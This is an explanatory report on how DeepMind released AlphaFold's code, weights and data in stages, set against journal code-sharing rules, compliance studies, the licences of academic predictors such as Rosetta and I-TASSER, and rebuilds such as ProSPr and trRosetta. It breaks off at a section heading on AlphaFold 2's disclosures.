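# AlphaFold's partial code releases and the academic norms of reproducibility

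## What academic norms ask of a protein-structure model

AlphaFold is a family of artificial intelligence systems, made by the London-based laboratory Google DeepMind, that predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first version entered an international prediction contest in 2018, and biologists now use its successors routinely. DeepMind described each version in a scientific paper and released its software in stages, but withheld some part every time. Other scientists have objected that published results should come with the means to check them and build on them.

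How much weight the objection deserves depends on the standard applied to DeepMind, and a fair judgement has to consider academic practice as well as written rules. Many journals have rules about sharing code and data, but academic scientists often fail to meet them. The universities behind the best-known structure predictors before AlphaFold charged companies for licences and did not let users redistribute the software.

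### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty common kinds, and their order along the chain is the protein's sequence. In the cell, the chain folds into a particular shape, and what the protein does depends on that shape. Reading a sequence from DNA is cheap, but John Moult of the University of Maryland said in CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) that finding a single protein's shape by experiment requires expensive equipment and can take years. Structure prediction is the attempt to compute the shape instead.

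Laboratories that determine a protein's shape deposit the positions of its atoms in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that dates from 1971 and holds more than 200,000 structures. Developers train prediction programs on these structures and use newly solved ones to check the predictions.

The most successful methods also use evolutionary information. The program searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences, position by position, in a table called a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). If two positions tend to mutate together, their amino acids are probably close to each other in the folded protein. These methods often needed alignments of a hundred thousand to a million sequences, as AlQuraishi explained in *AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019), and did badly on proteins with few known relatives.

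Since 1994 the field has measured progress in a contest held every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which Moult chairs. The organisers collect proteins whose structures a laboratory has solved but not yet made public. They give the sequences to the entrants, and independent scientists compare the predicted shapes with the experimental ones. In 2020 about 100 teams from more than 20 countries worked on around 100 proteins. A laboratory can offer its protein by ticking a box when it deposits the structure in the Protein Data Bank, which then withholds the entry, currently for eight weeks. If the organisers accept the protein, they ask the laboratory to keep any information about its structure from the public.

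The main score, the global distance test, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the predicted shape matches the experimental one. According to CASP, the differences that remain above 90 are about as large as the errors and artefacts of the experiments. CASP reports that entrants first got the overall fold of most proteins right in 2018, that many predictions rivalled experiments in 2020, and that predictions of protein complexes (several proteins bound together) improved enormously in 2022. Progress plateaued in some key areas in 2024.

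### The parts of a release

A modern structure predictor consists of several things that its developers can publish or withhold one by one.

| Part | What it is |
|---|---|
| Method description | The paper and its supplement, sometimes with pseudocode: a step-by-step account of the algorithm that people can read but computers cannot run |
| Input pipeline | The software that turns a sequence into the features the network reads, including the database searches for the MSA |
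| Inference code | The program that runs the trained network on a new input |
| Weights | The numbers that the network learned in training |
| Training code | The program that produces the weights from data |
| Training data | The structures and sequences the network learned from, or at least an exact list of them |
| Outputs | The predicted structures themselves |

A biologist who has sequenced a new protein from a soil bacterium and wants to know its shape cannot get it from the CASP contest, which does not model proteins on request. She needs a prediction program, and how far she gets depends on which of the items in the table its developers have released.

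If a paper releases only its model's predictions, a researcher studying a new protein won't find it among them. If it releases everything except the predictions, she can predict her protein's structure, but she can't inspect the predictions behind the paper's accuracy figures to see how well the model did on similar proteins.

A researcher who has only the method description can learn how the system works and, if she is also a competent machine-learning engineer, write her own version, though this is slow. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a May 2024 protest against how DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3, Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight other scientists estimated that turning the model's pseudocode into working code would take months.

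A missing input pipeline is easy to overlook. The network takes features computed from the sequence and its alignment, not the bare sequence, and they must be in exactly the form used in training. Without the pipeline, a biologist has to write her own and hope that it matches. The database searches are also demanding. RoseTTAFold, a predictor that academic researchers built in 2021 before DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code, searches two sequence databases of 46 and 272 gigabytes and a set of known structures of over 100 gigabytes, according to its installation guide, Rosetta Commons' *RoseTTAFold*.

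A researcher needs both the weights and the inference code to run a protein-structure model. If she has only the weights, she has to reconstruct the network exactly from the paper. Without the weights, the code runs but its predictions are worthless. She could train the network herself, but that takes training code, data and a great deal of computing, and Wankowicz and colleagues describe the cost of training as becoming prohibitive for academic institutions.

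When only the training code is missing, a biologist can still predict her protein's structure and may never notice the omission. It matters later if the network predicts her family of proteins poorly and she wants to train it further on new examples, or if a colleague wants to know which part of the method accounts for its accuracy. Without the training data, or a list of it, she cannot tell whether a good-looking prediction shows that the network generalizes to her protein or whether the training data included a close relative.

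Each part of a model can carry its own licence. If the weights are free for non-commercial use only, a researcher who joins a start-up can no longer use them for her work there. Developers can also keep all the parts and run a web server that returns outputs on request, which lets them decide who may use the model, how often, and for which molecules.

Other developers are in the biologist's position too, because they build new methods from existing ones. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes how a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places at the seventeenth CASP in 2026. The team's framework, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and then selects among the candidate structures. A team can work this way only with engines it can run in bulk on its own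 machines.

### Testing, rerunning, rebuilding

Critics and defenders of a partial release often mean different things by "checking".

CASP is a blind test in which entrants predict protein structures they could not have seen, and assessors compare the predictions with experimental results without needing to see any code. The comparison is strong evidence of accuracy, because there was no published answer to copy or to tune the program towards. But the test covers only about a hundred proteins, included because laboratories happened to have solved them that year, and the people who built the system make the predictions. It doesn't show whether a biologist would get equally good results from whatever the developers later release.

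Rerunning a system means using its developers' own code and weights. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, use the term "methods reproducibility" for running the same code on the same data. A rerun shows whether the published program produces the published figures. It also lets outsiders try the program on proteins that its developers did not choose, which is often the more useful test for a working biologist. But a rerun also reproduces any mistakes. If some of the test proteins were in the training set, everyone who reruns the system will get the same inflated score.

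Samuel and Mietchen point out that the same code may give different results on a different computer set-up, or because the data source has changed in the meantime. Changing data is a problem for structure prediction because its databases keep growing. Rosetta Commons tells new users of RoseTTAFold to download a file of known structures dated March 2021, and links separately to the March 2020 file that the developers used for their benchmarks on the 2020 CASP proteins. The date matters because structures that were secret during that contest could have entered the archive by March 2021, which would let the program look up structures it is supposed to predict.

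Rebuilding means writing new code from the published description. It is the real test of the paper, because a rebuilt system that falls short may point to a step the paper left out. Samuel and Mietchen class such work as "results reproducibility", in which others follow the original procedures as closely as they can to see whether they get the same results. Retraining means producing new weights from data. Only retraining can show that the training procedure yields the reported accuracy, and it also allows experiments on the method itself, such as removing one component and training again to see the effect. It is also by far the most expensive check.

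A developer can do very well in a blind test without releasing anything. The test is then good evidence that the predictions are accurate, but readers have to take the developer's word for how the system makes them.

### The written rules

Journals have tightened their rules on sharing data and code over the past fifteen years. In February 2011 *Science* began to require authors to supply both to other researchers on request. It now requires all data and code to be in the paper or in a permanent public repository, with exceptions for cases such as security concerns or personal privacy (*Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals*, 2025). *PLOS Computational Biology*, a leading journal for work like AlphaFold's, has required authors since 30 March 2021 to share any code that supports a publication unless legal or ethical restrictions prevent it. Cadwallader, Mac Gabhann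 and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing code sharing in the computational biology community*, say that the journal acted because its community wanted a stronger position and most of its members already shared their code.

Not every journal goes so far. In *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research*, Sharma, Ayyala and colleagues (2024) found that five of eight leading computational biology journals required code sharing, among them *Bioinformatics*, *Nature Biotechnology* and *Nature Methods*. The other three encouraged it or required it only on request. (*Nature* has its own written code policy, which became the centre of the dispute over AlphaFold 3.) Mandates are rarer in ecology and evolution, where 38.2% of 275 journals required authors to share data and 26.9% required them to share code, according to *From policy to practice*. Of the journals that required code, 77% asked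 for it in time for peer review.

Economics and political science have gone furthest in enforcing reproducibility norms. Brodeur et al. (2026) drew on 12 journals in those fields, all of which require authors to publish their data and code with the article. Most of the 12 also employ a data editor, who enforces the policy and checks before publication that the code reproduces the results.

Funders have been less strict, issuing recommendations and guidelines that include code sharing. Sharma and colleagues judge that such recommendations often have little effect on what researchers make available. The open-access mandate of the US National Institutes of Health covers articles, not software.

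The rules cover data and code, but the weights of a neural network like AlphaFold are not obviously either. Nobody wrote them, as a person writes code, or measured them, as a laboratory measures data. An author could publish every line of a program, withhold the weights, and claim to have met a code policy, although the program can't make predictions without them. A rule that required whatever another scientist needs to obtain the published result would cover the weights. *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, the 2018 study of the *Science* policy, states the underlying principle in similar terms, as enough information for other researchers to reproduce the findings.

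CASP entrants write an abstract describing their method, a custom older than most of the journal rules and much less demanding. In the 2018 round, the organisers let some groups compete anonymously, but even those groups had to supply a description for release, with identifying details removed. The organisers said the contest serves the community best when people can study methods alongside their performance. They also reserved the right to name the top performers in each category, including anonymous ones, and expected any group that published its results independently to give up its anonymity. They did not ask for code.

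Wankowicz and colleagues hold scientists to a much higher standard than CASP set for its entrants. They want published work to be "usable, scalable, and transparent", and they say that a company that discloses less should announce its results on its own website, not in a journal. This is the view of ten signatories and several dozen researchers who endorsed them within days, many of them prominent in structural biology.

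### How often scientists comply

Stodden and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, drew a random sample of 204 papers published in *Science* after its 2011 policy on sharing data and code took effect. They asked the authors for data and code and tried to reproduce the findings. They obtained material for 44% of the papers and reproduced the findings for 26%.

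*Replicability or reproducibility?* reports that only 24 of the 204 papers provided their code and data through links or supplementary files. Stodden and colleagues wrote to request the material for the other 180. About a quarter of those contacted never replied, and others asked for reasons, made promises they did not keep, or sent the researchers back to the supplement. The researchers obtained material for 36% of these papers, or about 65, which together with the first 24 makes up the 44%. The paper describes the 26% reproducible share as an estimate, so it deserves less confidence than the 44%. By either figure, most authors had broken a rule that they had accepted by publishing in the journal.

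More recent figures for *Science* are better, though not by as much as the stricter rule would suggest. *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* reports what the firm DataSeer found when it ran language-processing software over 2,680 papers from 2021 to 2024. Every paper had a statement on data availability, and 69% shared data. Of the papers that generated code, 41% shared it, compared with 29% for the publisher PLOS and 8% for Taylor & Francis. The software counted a paper as generating code if the text mentioned a command-line program or programming environment, which must include some papers that only ran a standard package. The true rate of compliance is therefore probably somewhat above 41%. Still, *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*, from the publishers' association STM, confirms that many authors did not share the code needed to run the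 packages they had used. Some pointed to data that would become public only after the paper did.

Computational biology, the field closest to AlphaFold, does a little better. Sharma and colleagues randomly chose 453 papers from 2016 to 2021 from the eight journals whose policies they had classified. About half of the papers shared some analysis code. That count is generous, because any analysis code qualified and nobody checked whether it was complete. Only one paper in ten had organised its code in a structured and reproducible way.

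Shared code often does not run. Samuel and Mietchen collected Jupyter notebooks, files that combine code with its results, from the online repositories of biomedical papers and reran them automatically. All the listed software could be installed for 10,388 notebooks. Of these, 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 (8.5%) gave results identical to the original. Most of the failures came from poor documentation of the other software the notebooks needed. A person who could email the author and spend time on the problem would do better than an automatic pipeline, so 8.5% is a lower bound. But *OpenSAFELY* reports a study of more than 2,000 deposits in a Harvard archive, in which 74% of files in the statistical language R failed to finish, and 56% still failed after the researchers had cleaned them up.

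AlphaFold is also a product of machine learning, a field that rarely shared code around the time of the first AlphaFold. A survey summarised in *Replicability or reproducibility?* found code for 6% of 400 algorithms presented at two top AI conferences, and pseudocode for a third. Code sharing then improved quickly. According to *How can we make sound replication decisions?*, an organised effort at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, raised it from below 50% to nearly 75% in a single year. The paper also cites a study in which less than half of the available code would run, even after the researchers had contacted its authors. Data sharing has been low in the social sciences too. University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility* describes an examination of 600 quantitative papers from 2009 to 2018, of which 24% had made their data available.

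By these numbers, many research groups withhold their code, but the comparison makes DeepMind look better than it should. The surveys in biomedicine mostly count the scripts scientists use to analyse their data, and Sharma and colleagues deliberately left out software tools and the source code of algorithms. A structure predictor is itself the finding its paper reports, not a by-product like an analysis script, so a reader who cannot run it has not received what the paper describes. The closer comparison is with the structure predictors that universities were distributing when AlphaFold arrived.

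### The licences on the leading academic tools

The best of these tools were also restricted. According to AlQuraishi, two of them, Rosetta and I-TASSER, combined with predicted contacts between amino acids, were the state of the art for proteins with new folds until the 2016 CASP. DeepMind's first AlphaFold used some of Rosetta's formulas for the energy of a folded protein.

Rosetta is a suite of modelling programs that more than a hundred laboratories, the Rosetta Commons, have developed over two decades. Anyone can read its source code on GitHub, but the preamble to the *Rosetta Software Non-Commercial License Agreement* states that the software is not "Open Source" by the standard definition. Staff of universities, government laboratories and non-profit institutes may use and modify it for free for their own non-commercial work. A university scientist doing contract research for a company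 that will own the results does not qualify for free use. Licensees may not distribute the software, except for modified copies kept on GitHub.

Companies have to buy a Rosetta licence from the University of Washington. According to *Rosetta*, a page by the university's licensing office, UW CoMotion, the price depends on how many people the company employs worldwide, however few of them will use the program. The income funds conferences, internships, small grants, user support and code testing for the community, according to Rosetta Commons' *Software Download*. The NIH, the National Science Foundation, the European Research Council and a number of charities, all listed in the licence, funded Rosetta's development. Public funding evidently did not oblige the developers to make the software free for everyone.

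I-TASSER, from Yang Zhang's laboratory, followed the same pattern. Under the University of Michigan's undated *End User License Agreement*, a company paid $20,000 a year to use the program on up to five computers. The company received the source code and could adapt it for internal purposes, but could not pass on the program or anything derived from it. In January 2015 the software firm DNASTAR (2015) announced that it had become the only authorised commercial distributor of I-TASSER. It sold the program as NovaFold and expected two NIH grants to support its further development.

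The laboratory, now in Singapore, still separates academic users from the rest. Zhang Lab's *I-TASSER/D-I-TASSER Server Registration* restricts the web servers to academic research and rejects registrations from commercial or free email addresses. Downloading the software requires a separate registration. According to Zhang Lab's *C-I-TASSER download*, that variant of the program is free for academic and non-profit researchers, but commercial users have to write to the lab. MODELLER, another long-established program, needs a licence key that is free only to academic non-profit institutions, so even the NIH's own laboratories have to apply for a different licence.

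All these restrictions concern who may use a program and for what. If the biologist with the bacterial protein works at a university, she can install Rosetta, run it on any sequence as often as her computers allow, and read and change the source code. Charging companies and forbidding redistribution were ordinary practice in the field, and a DeepMind licence limited to non-commercial use would have been consistent with it. A paper about a leading predictor that gave academics no program to run would have departed much further from that practice.

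RoseTTAFold shows how the custom carried over to neural networks. Its code was released under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, but its trained weights and data were released under a separate licence for non-commercial use only. The code predicts nothing useful without the weights, so a company gained little from the MIT licence unless it was ready to train the network itself. The installation guide explains how to run RoseTTAFold but not how to train it. One of the two ways of running it also requires PyRosetta, which needs another licence.

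In 2026, Rosetta Commons still offers RoseTTAFold free to academics and for a fee to companies. Two of its newer tools, RF3 (the third generation of RoseTTAFold) and RFdiffusion3 (which designs new proteins), carry a BSD licence, so companies can use them free too. Rosetta Commons' *Open Rosetta* describes a project to move the whole community to an open-source model.

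## AlphaFold at CASP13: code that ran only on the contest proteins

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, for its thirteenth round, and won the category for proteins that resemble no known structure. It discussed its method with the other entrants in December, published a full paper thirteen months later, and released part of the software with the paper. But the software worked only on inputs that DeepMind had prepared for the contest proteins, so a biologist could not use the released version on a new protein.

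### From an alignment to a shape

*Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans et al., 2020), DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, describes a two-stage system. A neural network predicts the distances between a protein's amino acids, and a separate procedure then looks for a three-dimensional shape that fits those distances.

The network's input comes from the multiple sequence alignment, which AlphaFold built with the public program HHblits. AlphaFold then fitted a statistical model to the alignment to measure how strongly each pair of positions mutates together. The model produces 484 numbers for every pair, one for each combination of the 22 symbols that can appear at the two positions (the twenty amino acids, an unknown one and a gap). The network takes these numbers as input, along with others that describe each position on its own.

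AlphaFold's network handles pairs of amino acids much as other networks handle the pixels of a photograph. A protein of 150 amino acids becomes an image of 150 by 150 pixels, one for each pair. The network consists mainly of 220 residual blocks, groups of layers that each compute a correction and add it to their input, which makes it possible to train very deep networks. The blocks combine each pixel with others 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels away, in a repeating cycle, so information spreads quickly across the image. To save memory, the network processes only tiles of 64 by 64 pixels at a time, and the program averages the predictions from many overlapping tiles to cover the whole protein.

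For each pair of amino acids, the network divides the distances from 2 to 22 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) into 64 equal bins and assigns a probability to each bin. DeepMind called the full set of these distributions a distogram. Most earlier methods predicted only whether two amino acids were in contact, usually defined as within 8 ångströms. A distogram carries more information, including how uncertain each prediction is. Predictions with narrow distributions tended to be accurate.

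DeepMind then turned the distogram into a potential, a function that gives every possible shape of the protein a number, which is lower for shapes that agree better with the predictions. It has three terms:

V(shape) = − Σ log [ P(d | sequence, MSA) / P(d | length) ] + V(torsion) + V(clash)

The sum runs over all pairs of amino acids, and d is the distance between the two in the shape under test. The numerator comes from the distogram. The denominator comes from a smaller reference network, which DeepMind trained on the same structures but gave little more than the protein's length, so it learned only how common each distance is in proteins generally. Suppose the main network gives a pair a 30% chance of being 6 ångströms apart and the reference network gives it 3%. Putting the pair at that distance lowers a shape's score by log 10, or about 2.3. If both networks give 3%, the pair doesn't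 change the score, because the sequence has added no information about that distance. The torsion term favours the angles along the chain that another network predicts, and the clash term, taken from Rosetta, penalises atoms that overlap.

The last stage is gradient descent. The program describes a shape by two angles for each amino acid. It starts from angles drawn from the network's predictions, calculates how the potential would change if each angle turned slightly, and turns them all in the direction that lowers the potential. The shape settles after a few hundred steps, but the result depends on the starting angles. In the contest, DeepMind therefore ran 5,000 descents for each protein, most of them from slightly disturbed copies of the best shapes so far, and kept the shape with the lowest potential. Rosetta then added the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from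 the backbone, and made small adjustments.

Nearly all the accuracy came from the distance term. Senior and colleagues measured accuracy with the TM score, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the overall shape of the predicted backbone with the real one. The average over 377 test proteins was about 0.64. It fell to 0.27 without the distance term, and only slightly without either of the other terms.

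### The contest result

At CASP13, DeepMind competed with 97 other groups on 84 proteins, which the assessors divided into 104 separately scored domains. No known structure could serve as a template for 31 of the domains, and another 12 were borderline. According to Senior and colleagues, AlphaFold reached a TM score of 0.7 or more on 24 of these 43 domains, and the next best group on 14. The assessors gave AlphaFold 52.8 points on the 31 clear cases and the runner-up 36.6. AlphaFold did not use templates, yet on the 61 domains that had one it ranked fourth by each group's first-choice prediction and first by the best of five.

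AlQuraishi calculated that progress at CASP13 was about twice the recent rate, and that the gap between first and second place was unusually large. He also thought protein structure prediction was far from solved, particularly for practical uses such as drug discovery, where the exact position of a few atoms matters more than the general fold. DeepMind's team agreed that biologists could not yet rely on its predictions for a detailed understanding of difficult structures.

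The blind test established how accurate DeepMind's predictions were. It is weaker evidence for the exact procedure in the *Nature* paper, because DeepMind changed its system partway through the contest. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2019) describes three methods, each guided by a network's distance predictions. For the earlier proteins, DeepMind used two that assembled structures from short fragments by a long random search, the usual approach at the time. It used the third, gradient descent, only from protein T0975 onward, together with a newly trained network. For the *Nature* paper, DeepMind also ran gradient descent on the earlier proteins and reported that it beat fragment assembly in every category. That comparison is informative, but part of it took place outside the contest.

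### From no plans to a partial release

Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose own method had done poorly at CASP13, published a long account of the meeting on his blog on 9 December 2018, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi 2018). He reported that DeepMind had promised a paper but had no plans to release the source code, and that it was unlikely to open a public prediction server soon, though it seemed willing to consider one later. He still found its researchers generally forthcoming about their method and keen for others to build on it.

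He was harder on his academic colleagues. Because CASP takes place every two years, research groups withheld their discoveries until the results were out, and so repeatedly duplicated each other's work. He thought that Jinbo Xu's group, which had also moved from predicting contacts to predicting distances, and Yang Zhang's group, which had a sophisticated program for building structures, together knew enough to make something that might have rivalled AlphaFold. He wanted the field to publish more often, with source code that would let others reproduce the training. Neither DeepMind nor its competitors did well by that standard in 2018, although academics could download the leading university programs.

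AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from simple ideas and half from the engineering of the network. If so, he wrote, academic groups should be able to make substantial gains fairly soon.

*Nature* received DeepMind's paper on 2 April 2019, accepted it on 10 December and published it online on 15 January 2020. The journal thanked AlQuraishi by name as one of the reviewers. By then DeepMind had decided to release some code after all, but it did not explain the change in the paper. Eleven of the 19 authors declared that they had filed provisional patent applications on machine learning for predicting protein structures.

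### What DeepMind released

The release covered the first stage of the system, the prediction of distances and angles, and left out what came before and after it.

| Part | In DeepMind's release |
|---|---|
| Method description | The paper, with the network's settings and training schedule |
| Input pipeline | Missing; ready-made inputs for the CASP13 proteins instead |
| Inference code | Present for the distogram, reference and torsion networks; missing for the step that builds the structure |
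| Weights | Present for all three networks |
| Training code | Missing |
| Training data | A list of the protein domains used for training and testing; the structures themselves were already public |
| Outputs | Predicted distograms for the CASP13 proteins |

DeepMind put the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, and the weights and data under a Creative Commons licence that does not. RoseTTAFold's developers chose the same split a year later, and it fitted the custom of the field.

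The README, the text file that introduces the software, shows the limits of the release most plainly. *AlphaFold-baseline*, a GitHub user's copy of the package, includes a later version of it (Charmve, 2021). The README states in bold, "This code can't be used to predict structure of an arbitrary protein sequence." DeepMind explained that the code could predict structures only for the CASP13 dataset. The software for generating the features was "tightly coupled to our internal infrastructure as well as external tools", and DeepMind had no plan to make it open source. The README has no comparable explanation for the missing structure-building step, which depended on Rosetta. DeepMind used Rosetta under a licence that forbids passing the software on.

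DeepMind probably added the warning after users had run into the problem, since it refers readers to an existing issue thread in the code repository, where users post questions and complaints. An apparently earlier version of the README has neither the warning nor the long table of input features, which DeepMind provided so that people experienced in computing them could reconstruct the missing software. The paper's code availability statement mentioned "input data for the CASP13 targets" but did not state explicitly that the program would run only on those targets.

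A researcher who downloaded everything could run a single script on a contest protein. The script ran four slightly different distogram networks, four reference networks and one torsion network, averaged the results of each kind, and joined the tiles into a complete distogram. The researcher could then compare this with DeepMind's own distogram for the protein, which was in the same download, to check whether the published weights produced the published predictions.

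The released code produced a distogram but not a structure, although DeepMind had won the contest with structures that had high TM scores. To get a structure, a researcher had to write the gradient descent herself from the equations in the paper and obtain her own copy of Rosetta. She also had to use the inputs as DeepMind had prepared them. These made up most of the download, at 43.5 gigabytes, compared with 210 megabytes for the weights. For a protein of 300 amino acids, the pair inputs alone, at 484 values per pair, come to more than 43 million values.

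A biologist studying a protein outside the contest, such as one from a soil bacterium, had to compute the networks' inputs. The README's table listed fifteen required features. Some were trivial, such as the length of the sequence, and DeepMind supplied short pieces of code for several others. The hardest was the statistical model of co-evolving positions, for which the README described the method and cited a paper. One outside programmer showed that the work was feasible by publishing a script that computed the features with public tools, along with a version of the networks for a different machine-learning library. Anyone rebuilding the pipeline could also check it by running it on a contest protein and comparing the result with DeepMind's file. But the work required expertise in sequence analysis that most biologists who wanted a structure didn't have.

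Few outsiders could therefore find out how AlphaFold performed on proteins of their own choosing. This mattered because its accuracy, like that of similar methods, depended on how many relatives a protein had. Senior and colleagues also acknowledged that AlphaFold was more accurate on their own test set of 377 domains than on the contest's. To judge how far to trust a prediction, a biologist had to rely on results from the contest's 104 domains and from that test set, on which only DeepMind had run the full system.

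When DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in 2021, the blog post *AlphaFold 2 is here* reported that there was "no small print this time".

### ProSPr and trRosetta

Other scientists had begun to rebuild the system before DeepMind's paper came out. Using what DeepMind had presented at CASP13, a group at Brigham Young University in Utah, led by Dennis Della Corte, wrote ProSPr, its own version of AlphaFold's distance-predicting network, and made it public in 2019. In *ProSPr*, a conference abstract for March 2020, Billings, Hedelius and colleagues wrote that they built it because DeepMind had expressed no plan to publish its code. DeepMind had released some of the code by the time of the conference, but the partial release did not make ProSPr redundant.

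After DeepMind's paper appeared, Stern, Hedelius and colleagues revised their program ProSPr to follow it more closely, with the same 220 residual blocks. They report in *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network ProSPr for Accurate Protein Distance Predictions* (2021) that after CASP14, in 2020, they learned several competing teams had used ProSPr because the AlphaFold code "was not easily usable by the community". They are describing their own program's success, but the teams did have a practical reason to use it. CASP entrants have to predict new proteins, and DeepMind's package could not do that unless users built their own input pipeline.

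Stern and colleagues also published what DeepMind had withheld: the training scripts, the training data and a function that builds the network's input from a sequence and its alignment. They believed they were the first to release reproducible training scripts for a deep-learning method of structure prediction. Each of their three models took about two months to train on a single graphics processor, while DeepMind's networks had trained for about five days on eight. A university group could therefore afford to retrain a system of this size, though slowly, unlike the later models whose training costs Wankowicz and colleagues called prohibitive. Outsiders trying to reproduce the first AlphaFold mainly lacked software and technical detail.

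The other successor, trRosetta, came from a more established group, with members at Nankai University, the University of Washington, where Rosetta's David Baker works, and other institutions. The preprint, *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted inter-residue orientations* (Yang, Anishchenko et al., 2019), appeared on 18 November 2019, two months before DeepMind's paper. trRosetta adopted the idea of predicting a distribution over distances and minimising a potential made from it. Its network also predicts how the amino acids in each pair are oriented relative to each other, and Rosetta builds the structure.

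Another group released the code and trained network for a system built on AlphaFold's ideas, and set up a web server for it. Biologists could use it to predict the structures of new proteins, though they still could not run AlphaFold itself on them.

On the 31 template-free domains from CASP13, Yang and colleagues report an average TM score of 0.625 for trRosetta and 0.587 for AlphaFold. Using only predicted distances, without orientations, trRosetta scored 0.592. An independent group had thus reached about the same accuracy by a similar route, which supports DeepMind's central claim that good distance predictions are enough to fold a protein. AlQuraishi had also guessed correctly that academics would catch up quickly, at least with the 2018 system.

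The comparison favours trRosetta, as its developers recognised. They excluded every structure released after the contest began from the training data, but they trained the network later, when the databases held more sequences and the contest's answers were no longer secret. They called for confirmation in a future blind test. They also tried trRosetta on 131 difficult proteins from CAMEO, an automatic test that runs continuously between CASPs. All were newer than the training data, and trRosetta scored about 9% higher than the best competing server. AlphaFold had the stronger blind result, but other scientists could test only trRosetta for themselves.

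*The whole is greater than its parts* (Billings, Morris and Della Corte, 2021) compared AlphaFold and trRosetta with ProSPr, the Brigham Young group's own system, by measuring how many of each method's most confident contacts were real on 41 CASP13 proteins. AlphaFold averaged 84.9%, trRosetta 82.3% and ProSPr 81.1%. RaptorX, the winner of CASP13's separate contest in contact prediction, had 82.2%. ProSPr came within four percentage points of AlphaFold, so DeepMind's description of the network was good enough for others to build something close to it. The remaining gap could have many causes, since ProSPr used different input features and much coarser distance bins.

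For this comparison, the group took AlphaFold's predictions from the distograms that DeepMind had posted. It then tested two proteins from outside the contest that differ in only three amino acids but fold into quite different shapes. Telling such a pair apart is hard for any method that depends on alignments, and useful to people who engineer proteins. Here the group used only trRosetta and ProSPr, which it called the most accessible networks. AlphaFold had been the most accurate of the three on the contest proteins, but there were no ready-made AlphaFold predictions for this pair.

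ProSPr's later results suggest how much the input pipeline matters. On 61 proteins from CASP14, Stern and colleagues found an average contact accuracy of 65.6%, but only 44% for amino acids far apart in the sequence. These figures can't be compared directly with those from CASP13, which used different proteins. Stern and colleagues suspected that their alignments had reduced accuracy. The alignments often contained very few sequences because the team had not searched the large collections of DNA from environmental samples. They had rebuilt the network and published everything needed to train it, but the likely weakness was in the database searches, which DeepMind had left out of its release.

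## AlphaFold 2 at CASP14: the wait for the code, and what was released

In July 2021, DeepMind released code and weights for AlphaFold 2, this time including the database searches, so biologists could run the program on any protein sequence. This was seven and a half months after it announced its result at the fourteenth CASP contest (CASP14). In the meantime, a university group had built a rival system from little more than a half-hour talk by DeepMind.

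### One network from alignment to structure

DeepMind kept little of the 2018 design, in which a network predicted distances and a separate search looked for a shape that fitted them. It had trained that network only on distances and angles, so the network could predict a set of distances that no real shape satisfies. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a single network that takes a sequence and its multiple sequence alignment and returns the positions of the atoms. DeepMind trained this network end to end, using the error in the final structure to adjust every layer, including those that process the alignment.

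AlphaFold 2 also works directly on the aligned sequences. Its predecessor received a statistical summary of how pairs of positions mutate together, which loses any pattern involving three or more positions.

The new network mainly uses attention, which computes how much weight each item in the input should give every other item. The 2018 network combined each pair of amino acids with nearby pairs, but amino acids far apart in the sequence often touch in the folded protein, and attention can connect them directly.

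The network keeps two tables. One represents the alignment, with a row for each related sequence and a column for each position, and the other has an entry for each pair of positions. A stack of 48 blocks, which DeepMind named Evoformer blocks, updates each table from the other. If the alignment suggests that positions A and B are close, the network records this in the pair table, where it may imply that C and D are close too. The next block can then give more weight to any sign in the alignment that C and D mutate together. The blocks also update pairs in triangles, because the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C.

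The last part, the structure module, treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and over eight rounds the module moves and rotates them into place. The program then feeds the result back through the whole network three more times. A final adjustment with a standard physical model removes clashes between atoms but does not make the structure more accurate.

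DeepMind trained the network on structures released up to 30 April 2018. In a step called self-distillation, it used a first version of the network to predict structures for 355,993 sequences with no known structure. It then trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of the high-confidence predictions and real structures. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips.

### The contest result

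AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 was 92.4 out of 100, above the level at which CASP attributes the remaining differences to experimental error. Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that it gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had been best on about a third. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. Jumper and colleagues reported a median error in backbone position of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best group.

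DeepMind's staff did some of this work by hand. *AlphaFold 2* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2020), their slides for the meeting, lists the interventions. They folded a very large RNA polymerase in four parts and used the parts as templates for the whole. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, they added five sequences to the alignment and tried extra versions of the network until one produced a high-confidence prediction. For a protein that pumps drugs out of cells, they sorted the templates into groups to get models with different opening angles. The team could later handle the polymerase automatically, but outsiders would need the code to find out how well the program worked without manual help.

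### What DeepMind disclosed, and to whom

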